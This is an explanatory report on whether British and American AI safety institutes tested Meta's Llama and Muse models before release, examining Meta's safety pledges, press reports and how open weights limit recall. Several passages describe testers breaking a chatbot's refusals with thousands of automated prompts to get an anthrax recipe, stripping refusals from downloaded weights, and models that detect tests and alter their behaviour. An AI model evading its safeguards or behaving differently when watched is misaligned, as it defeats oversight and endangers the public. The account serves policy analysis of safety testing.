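# Meta and government testing of Llama models before release

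## Government testing before release, and what open weights change

Since 2023 several governments have run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before the public can use them. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and both institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Meta joined other AI companies that year in endorsing such tests. It was also publishing Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download and alter. In April 2024 the press reported that the British institute had no early access to Meta's next model. In August 2024 the American institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not with Meta.

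Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. Government testing is done by a state body, such as the British or American institute. Third-party testing covers anyone outside the developer, whether a government, a company or a research group, so a company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if no state institute has seen it. For example, the research organisation Apollo Research evaluated a near-final version of Meta's Muse Spark shortly before its launch in April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). This was third-party testing before deployment, but it was not government testing because Apollo is not a government body.

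### What an institute does with a model

The testing looks much like an attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

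Testers can do this much through a service connection, usually an application programming interface (API). They send prompts to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers. The developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and testers see roughly what a paying customer would see.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testers therefore have reason to ask for a version with these safeguards reduced or switched off. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder Full, one of its two most capable models to that date. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports from the model card that Meta does not rule out that the model reaches the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats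 when it runs without safeguards. With the safeguards on, Meta rates the same model "moderate or lower" in all three of the risk areas it measures. An outsider with access only to the finished service could check the rating with safeguards but would learn much less about the risk without them. Testers can also try to break the safeguards, as the anthrax team did, but this is slower, and if the attempt fails they still don't know whether the safeguards held or the model lacked the knowledge.

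An institute with a copy of the weights has the fullest access to a model, because it can run the model on its own machines, retrain it, remove its refusals and examine its internal workings. Developers have been wary of giving that much access. Before the November 2023 summit where Britain announced its institute, British officials were negotiating how much they could examine the models of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all agreed in June to give some access. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, relaying a Financial Times report, says the talks covered sharing weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said sharing them would have "significant security implications", and the company preferred to try an API. Companies also feared leaks of proprietary information.

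These worries are sensible for a firm whose business depends on keeping its weights private. They apply less to a developer that plans to publish the weights in a few weeks, though it might still fear that an early leak would spoil its launch.

The tests concentrate on a few severe harms. According to The Star, the British institute's list consists of cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, which means roughly that a model acts on its own in ways its operators cannot correct or stop.

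Cyberattack is probably the easiest of these to measure, because testers can see whether an attack worked. One of the British institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Loss of control is harder to measure because there is no recipe to check or network to break into. Testers instead look for tendencies in a model's behaviour, but a model may behave well because it has detected the test. The British institute studies whether models detect tests and whether they then change their behaviour.

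An institute that finds a problem can advise the developer. The British team reports its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a repair or delay a launch, and companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their models. It can publish its findings, and it works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats. Its advice is most useful before a launch, when the developer can still easily delay the release or retrain the model.

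The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. A test can therefore take place without any public record, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who tested what.

### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The Star traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and does not mention Meta in that account. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By May 2026 it had £360 million in government funding and roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The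 models The Star mentions come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not Meta, but the article may not list every model the institute has tested.

In the same month, the US Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is smaller than its British counterpart, with funding of about $10 million for 2026, according to The Star. It works through testing agreements, which are voluntary memoranda that give it access to a developer's models before and after release.

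### Open weights and closed models

Suppose that a week after a model's launch, someone finds a prompt that reliably gets it to give instructions for producing anthrax. If the model is closed, people can use it only through the developer's own service. The developer can add a filter that afternoon, retrain the model over the following weeks, or shut the service down, and any fix reaches every user with their next request. If the developer has published the weights, it can post a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work, with the same flaw, on machines the developer does not control.

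Meta faced this problem with the first Llama, in February 2023. It intended the model only for a select group of researchers and organisations, but the model soon leaked online. According to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023), Meta sent take-down requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Such requests can get files removed from a website, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

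Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, including to stop refusing requests. Some protections are separate from the weights. Meta protects Muse Wonder Full partly with system-level classifiers, programs that run alongside the model to catch dangerous exchanges. A person running downloaded weights does not have to install such programs.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and explained in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had received additional safety training because open weights carry considerations of their own. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model from August, and trained it to be robust without the guardrails of Meta's own services. A test of Muse Spark 1.2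 through Meta's service would therefore not establish how safe Muse Spark Open is.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before publishing its full evaluation report. It said that the model had met its internal thresholds for release and that the report would be available soon. If a late report contains a worrying finding, a developer can still fix a closed model for everyone, but it can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

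Open weights can also benefit safety. Publishing them lets researchers and government institutes examine a model in depth without asking permission, and Meta says its open releases help advance safety work across the field. People disagree about whether testing after release is enough.

"Open weights" is a more exact term for these models than "open source", which Meta has often used, because the licences can restrict what people do with them. The licence for Muse Spark Open prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. It also requires firms with gross revenue above $20 million in a twelve-month period to negotiate a separate agreement with Meta before selling hosted access to the model. Terms like these give Meta a legal claim against violators but no technical means of stopping them.

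### Meta's releases, 2023 to 2026

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and every later Llama generation. It withheld the weights of the first Muse models, but later published those of some Muse models.

| Model | Release | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Yes |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Yes |
| Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | April 2025 | Yes |
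| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | No |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Yes |

Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2 as open source and free for research and commercial use, and Meta (2024) also called Llama 3 open source. The date given for Llama 3.1 is that of Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta changed course a year after Llama 4 with Muse Spark. Unlike the earlier Llama models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, people could not run Muse Spark on their own machines. They could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected partners could try it through a private API. In its newsroom post for the launch, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

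Meta returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training the small model on the large one's output. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few restrictions. Meta also released a far larger open model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, three days after launching Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the company offers the model through its API and its coding tool, and Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. By autumn 2026, Meta was keeping its strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones. Muse Ember followed on 9 November, and Meta's *Introducing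 Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for the routine work of AI agents.

A missed test before release matters most for the open models, because Meta could not have recalled any of them. The central factual question is therefore whether the British or the American institute tested any Llama model before Meta released it. The same question applies to Muse from 2026, but a missed test matters less where Meta keeps the weights.

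The evidence on government testing of Llama models before release is uneven. The pledges Meta signed in 2023 show what it endorsed, but not whether it followed through. Press reports describe events more directly but rely on unnamed sources. Official announcements of testing agreements are reliable evidence of who signed, but a company could also give an institute access informally. Meta chooses whether to identify outside testers in the reports on its own models. Its public case for open weights helps explain why it might have seen less need for early government access.

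Government institutes have also published tests of Llama models. Once a Llama model is released, an institute can download it like anyone else, so a government report on the model does not show that Meta cooperated or that testing began before the release.

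## The pledges Meta signed and the ones it declined

Between July 2023 and September 2026, Meta joined four collective pledges on the safety of advanced AI and refused a fifth. All five deal with scrutiny by outsiders, but a company could satisfy each one using only private testers, without giving the British or American institute a model before release.

| Text | Meta's decision | Outsiders who would test or audit | When |
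|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Joined | Independent experts | Before release |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement, November 2023 | Took part | External evaluators, with governments seeing that the work happens | Before and after release |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Joined | Third-party evaluators, home governments, or bodies those governments approve, "as appropriate" | Before release, and sometimes during training |
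| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Refused | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Before release, and afterwards |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | An independent auditor or evaluator | No stage or date set |

Joining was voluntary in every case, and only the EU code has a law behind it.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House announced the first pledge on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its fact sheet described the testing commitment as "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", done partly by independent experts. In the full text, the companies agreed to red-team (deliberately attack) every major new model within the scope of the commitments to find out what harm it could do, and to draw on independent specialists. They agreed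 to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, whether a model could copy itself, and social harms such as bias.

This wording lets the company choose the outsider, who could be a consultancy under contract to Meta or a university laboratory. Governments appear in a separate commitment, which Meta (2023) quoted in its written response to the Bletchley summit. It said the companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A developer could keep that promise by sending officials a summary of its own results. The commitments could hardly have guaranteed access for the British or American institute, since neither existed until November.

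The scope is also narrower than the fact sheet suggests. The commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Meta had released Llama 2 three days earlier, and it was weaker than GPT-4. Llama 3 did not overtake the best closed models of April 2024 either, and Meta's technical paper described the largest Llama 3.1 model as comparable to GPT-4, not more powerful. If "current" refers to the frontier at the time of each release, the testing pledge probably never covered any Llama model. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, Llama 3.1 is borderline and Llama 4 was almost certainly covered.

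Meta did not rely on this narrow reading in public. In its response to the summit, it offered its work on Llama 2 as an example of meeting the commitments. It also said it had joined because they reflected a consensus around things "we have been building into our products for years". If Meta thought the pledge described its existing practice, it had little reason to expect that it would have to let in a new kind of tester.

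The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. In theory, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose public promises deceive consumers, but a case would be hard to build on a pledge this loose.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, political leaders and company executives held a session on testing. The official record of the session is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". Britain chaired the summit, so this is the host's account of what the participants accepted, and it has no company signatures. It lists ten governments and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI,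 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

People have since disagreed about whether these companies promised to let the British institute test their models before release. If Meta did promise this, it was breaking the promise within six months, judging by press reports from April 2024.

Rishi Sunak presented the outcome as an agreement about access. In the UK government's press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he said that only the companies had tested new models until then, and that they should not "mark their own homework". He announced a "historic agreement" under which states and developers would jointly test models before and after launch. He said the British institute would play a vital role in leading this work. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that Meta had agreed to give the institute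 access to its next model.

Parts of the official statement support him. It says tests for potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". It also says that Britain had launched the institute to build public capacity for safety testing, and that the institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. The participants "welcomed" the institute's creation, spoke of the mutual benefit of international collaboration on evaluating models before deployment, and expressed a shared ambition to put the session's outcomes into practice. An institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. It is therefore fair to ask what the companies thought they were welcoming if they did not intend to give that access.

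The operative sentences are much weaker than this. According to the UK government, the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing. They then "acknowledged" a list of points. One makes developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety testing. In another, governments recognise their growing role "for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". A government can do this by asking a company to hire a competent private tester, without getting access to the model. The statement doesn't commit any company to hand over a model, and it leaves out everything an access arrangement would need to settle, such as how long before launch the testers get the model, whether they get weights or an API, and whether the developer switches off the safeguards.

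The location of Meta's development work also counts against the stronger reading. The role that governments recognise concerns frontier models "developed within their countries", in accordance with local law and in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". Meta develops its models mainly in the United States, so under this wording the US government had a better claim than the British government to oversee tests of Llama, and Britain's part depended on cooperation between the two. The statement adds that the rest of the paragraph does not reduce governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, a responsibility that Britain would share. This gives no government a right to see a foreign model early.

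Even the press release is worded more carefully outside the prime minister's quotation. It reports only that companies and governments agree the state has a role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models, which is close to the official wording. Its section on company support quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was "excited" about the institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised it a model. There is no quotation from Meta. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

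The narrower reading fits the text better. Meta supported external testing before release in principle and welcomed an institute set up to do some of it, but did not promise that institute access to Llama. Withholding access would therefore go against the spirit of the session without breaking any specific commitment in the statement. Meta was not part of the June agreement on access with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which remained the clearest early promise to Britain.

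### How Meta described outside testing in 2023

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies under several headings, including "Model evaluations and red teaming". Meta's answer, dated 20 October 2023 in one archive of AI policy documents, is the best evidence of what the company understood outside testing to mean when it attended.

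Meta said that "internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors" had red-teamed Llama 2. They tried to get harmful answers about criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled substances and unqualified medical or financial advice, using tricks such as misspelt questions, hypothetical scenarios and very long conversations. Meta also tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them. It did not say who ran the weapons tests or how, which matters because a state body with access to classified knowledge would have the most to add to tests of this kind.

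Meta's example of external red-teaming was a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. More than 2,500 people there attacked models from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This was third-party testing, but Meta had already published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July, so the findings could not have delayed or changed that release, though they could improve later models. For outside testing before the release, the document cites contract workers and vendors, all of whom Meta would have chosen and paid.

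No government appears as a tester. Meta did describe work connected with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that would soon house the American institute, but this was a programme to try out the agency's framework for managing AI risk. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly used Llama 2 to test and improve risk-management standards they were writing.

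Two other answers affect what an institute could have expected from Meta. Meta said it would restrict the unreleased weights of frontier models to people "whose job function requires" access, in line with a White House commitment on cybersecurity. Read strictly, that policy would deny government testers access to the weights before launch, but it would not rule out testing through an API. When asked how it would monitor for patterns of misuse after deployment, Meta referred to its answer on reporting vulnerabilities. For Llama 2, the reporting channels were a code-sharing page, two web forms and an email address, all of which depend on someone choosing to report a problem. Meta added that open licences do not suit every model, but it gave no criteria for deciding which models they suit and no role for outsiders in the decision.

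### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies, including Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Llama 3 had been out for a month, and Llama 3.1 followed two months later.

The Seoul text is the first of these pledges to name governments as possible evaluators. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before deployment. In these assessments, they should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered.

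Meta's home government is the United States. Under this clause, the British institute could take part only if Washington deemed it an appropriate body or Meta chose it as a third-party evaluator. The pledge is also only to consider results, so a company that never gave a government its model would have no government results to consider. The words "such as" and "as appropriate" let the company decide whether it needs an outside evaluation.

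Another clause makes this latitude almost explicit. Signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, civil society, academics and the public, take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company could comply by saying that no outsiders had been involved. That would still put the fact on record, and neither earlier pledge clearly required companies to disclose whether governments had been involved.

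The Seoul commitments went further than earlier pledges in two respects. They cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, while the White House commitments covered only models that surpassed them. This definition makes it much harder to leave out Llama 3.1, which Meta itself compared with GPT-4. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would name the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This promise is demanding for open-weight models because the company has to judge the risk correctly before release. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body enforces them.

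### Why Meta refused the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Signing is optional and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Meta reported in its technical paper that it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it had already built at least one model above the threshold.

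The code has the strictest requirements for outside evaluation of the five texts. Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own staff. The main exceptions are when the developer can show that the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or when it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer then describes its assessment in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI body, before putting the model on the market. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the code with American state bills, treats this report as the central document for outside assurance and says that it includes "independent external model evaluations" and independent security reviews.

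Even here, the evaluator can be a private company or a research group. The AI Office receives the report but need not test the model before release. The Act separately lets the Office evaluate models, and demand technical access to do so, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The British and American institutes lack this kind of legal power, but it is a power to investigate rather than a routine test before every launch.

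Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said the code would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

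Kaplan had a point if he meant outside evaluation. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators, which the code does in most cases. Kaplan did not single out this requirement or even the safety chapter, and the copyright chapter was also contentious. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so a company that objected only to the other chapters could still sign that one. Meta's refusal shows that it would not accept the whole package. It is weak evidence that Meta objected to outside testing as such, although Meta did decline the one pledge that would have made such testing a normal condition of release.

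### The accord of September 2026

Fourteen months later, on 29 September 2026, Meta signed a pledge that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly written. Press reports call it both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg signed it alongside Donald Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

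The account of Zuckerberg's role rests on several unnamed sources. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Gold had one source and confirmation from two more, and that Politico then confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting. According to this account, Zuckerberg talked to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at the dinner, discussed principles with Huang, and sent round a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

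Earlier in September, before the dinner, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that Zuckerberg had phoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator. Industry would have run either of the two versions then under consideration.

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" then makes its own assessment of whether it does. A committee of independent board members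 receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers includes a government tester. The wording is broad enough that a company could perhaps ask the American institute to act as its evaluator, but it could equally hire an accounting firm. The outsider assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which an auditor might do largely from documents and interviews, without testing whether the model will give instructions for making anthrax. The July 2023 commitments, though loose, included external testing of the systems themselves before release, whereas the accord provides for an audit of the company's safety processes and does not require it to happen before a launch.

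The timing of assessments matters most for open-weight models. Meta published Muse Spark Open sixteen days after the signing, and the accord did not require an outside assessment to be finished first. A company also cannot monitor a model during deployment, as the first layer calls for, once copies are running on other people's machines.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her description matches the quoted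 text.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Stan found no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also doubted that outsiders could do much. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agencies he mentioned, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, would deal with bad actors after something had gone wrong, whereas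 Sunak's idea was for a state institute to examine a model first.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which could one day include government tests. The accord currently gives no role to the American institute, whose independence had come into question by November. The institute had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

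## Press reports on the UK institute's access to Llama

After the Bletchley summit, British ministers said that AI companies had agreed to government tests before release. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Journalists soon asked whether the tests were happening. Two press reports, from February and April 2024, are the most direct public evidence about Meta and the British institute, though both rely heavily on unnamed sources.

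### The companies' questions in February 2024

The Financial Times reported in early February that large developers wanted the institute to explain its tests. Gale (2024) relayed the report for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* and named Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had volunteered. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and they urged it to work faster. Unnamed sources close to them pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results.

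These were reasonable questions. If a company plans to launch in four weeks and the institute needs six, the company has to postpone the launch or go ahead without the results.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that access for such tests was "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at the summit, and that the government expected companies to deal with any risks before launching. Both claims went further than the statement published by the UK government, which did not promise anyone access to a model. By February, officials were treating the summit as a promise of access, while people close to the companies were stressing how little the companies were obliged to do.

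The February report contains little about Llama. Meta may have been discussing a test with the institute, but a company can ask how long a test will take before it provides anything to be tested. The spokesperson said that testing was "already under way" without naming a model. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* gives Google's Gemini Ultra as an example of an unreleased model that the institute was testing. It also reports that the institute had set aside £1 million for work on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and spear-phishing (tricking a chosen person into giving up information or installing malware).

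### Politico's report of April 2024

Politico published a much more specific report on 26 April 2024. It said OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models, and that neither had given the British institute access for pre-release testing. Its sources were "four people close to the matter".

Four sources are good support for a claim like this, but "close to the matter" could describe a tester at the institute, a civil servant, a company employee or an outside adviser. A tester would know what the institute had received, while an adviser might only have heard about it. The four may also have got their information from the same place. However, Meta could easily have denied the claim if it was false. A senior Meta executive spoke to Politico for the same article, and the remarks it printed contain no denial.

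The article's date makes it harder to tell which model the sources meant. Meta had released the first two Llama 3 models on 18 April, eight days before the article appeared, yet Politico described Meta's next models as imminent. The reporters may have done most of their work before the launch, or they may have meant a larger Llama 3 model, which Meta was still training in April and released in July as part of Llama 3.1.

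If the sources meant the April models, the institute had no access to them before release. If they meant the larger model, Meta had almost three months left to provide it, but the institute is still unlikely to have tested the April models early. People who knew of such a test would hardly have described Meta as withholding access, and Meta could have mentioned the test in response to the story. The institute therefore probably did not test the first Llama 3 models before their release. The article doesn't establish what happened with Llama 3.1.

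### Nick Clegg's reply

The Meta executive was Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. At an event in London that month, he told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's "principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

Clegg's on-the-record response is the best support for the four anonymous sources. He did not dispute that the British institute lacked access, and he argued that Meta should not have to go through a separate process in every country. That would be an odd defence if Meta had already given Britain the model.

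The remarks Politico printed are still not a full admission. In them, Clegg did not say that the British institute had asked for a particular model and been turned down, or that Meta would refuse in future. A "principal" relationship with the American institute also does not rule out a lesser one with the British institute.

Clegg also did not explain what the American relationship involved. The US institute announced its first testing agreements only that August, and Meta was not a party to them. In June 2026 the US government was still urging Meta to share its models for review, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). Clegg's remark therefore does not show that the US institute tested Llama in Britain's place.

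Few governments had a testing institute in April 2024, so his complaint about duplication was weaker than it would have been if dozens had each wanted several weeks with every new model. Meta had also taken part in the summit session that welcomed Britain's institute. The British and American institutes were also working to reduce duplication. The AI Security Institute later wrote that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and begun to put joint testing into practice. Meta could have proposed a single round of tests for both institutes.

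Clegg's preference fits the emphasis on home governments in the following month's Seoul commitments, but fits less well with the cross-border cooperation Meta had endorsed at Bletchley.

### The other companies in the Politico report

Politico reported that OpenAI was in the same position as Meta, although OpenAI had joined other companies in promising access in June 2023 and Meta had not. The promise was for "early or priority access", according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), and it was unclear at the time what the companies would share. Even so, OpenAI had more to explain than Meta in April 2024.

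Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release either, according to Politico, even though it had launched new models in March. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on how such tests might be done. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement", he told Politico. Before the Bletchley summit, a source on the government side who was close to the British talks with companies had made a similar point to the Financial Times, according to Information Age. The source said that the companies were not being obstructive and that "there is no button these companies can just press to make it happen".

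That left Google DeepMind as the only leading developer known to have given the institute early access, which is consistent with the example of Gemini Ultra. Public accounts don't show how long the institute had that model or whether Google removed any safeguards for the tests.

One commenter on an online forum disputed Politico's article, writing that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong. The commenter added that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, but that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is much weaker evidence than Politico's four sources and Clegg's reply. If it is true, it suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic also shared models early, but not that Meta did.

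Of the four developers, Meta differed mainly in the reason it gave. Clark described a practical problem that Anthropic was trying to solve, while Clegg objected to the arrangement itself, or at least to repeating it from country to country.

Anthropic's position changed within months. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published results from tests of its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release in October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two had never before shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. Also in November, government institutes described a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 in a document from NIST, the US standards agency, but Meta had already released that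 model in July.

### What British officials have said since

The institute's own publications from 2024 contain little about which companies cooperated. In May, a few weeks after the Politico article, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* described real engagement from leading companies on pre-deployment testing but named none of them. The institute also published its first results, from April tests of five models that were already public. It identified the models only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew which models they were or whether it had the latest versions. Llama 3 came out in the month of the tests, so one of the five could have been a Llama model.

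The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the voluntary arrangement at about the same time, because the government could test a model only if the company agreed. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported the criticism alongside the results. Before its name changed in February 2025, the AI Safety Institute said it had carried out "several pre-deployment tests". By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That total includes tests before and after release, so it could include Llama models that the institute downloaded.

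A question submitted on 2 January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their most recent frontier models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. For Meta, that would have meant Llama 4, since Muse did not appear until April.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the full exchange.

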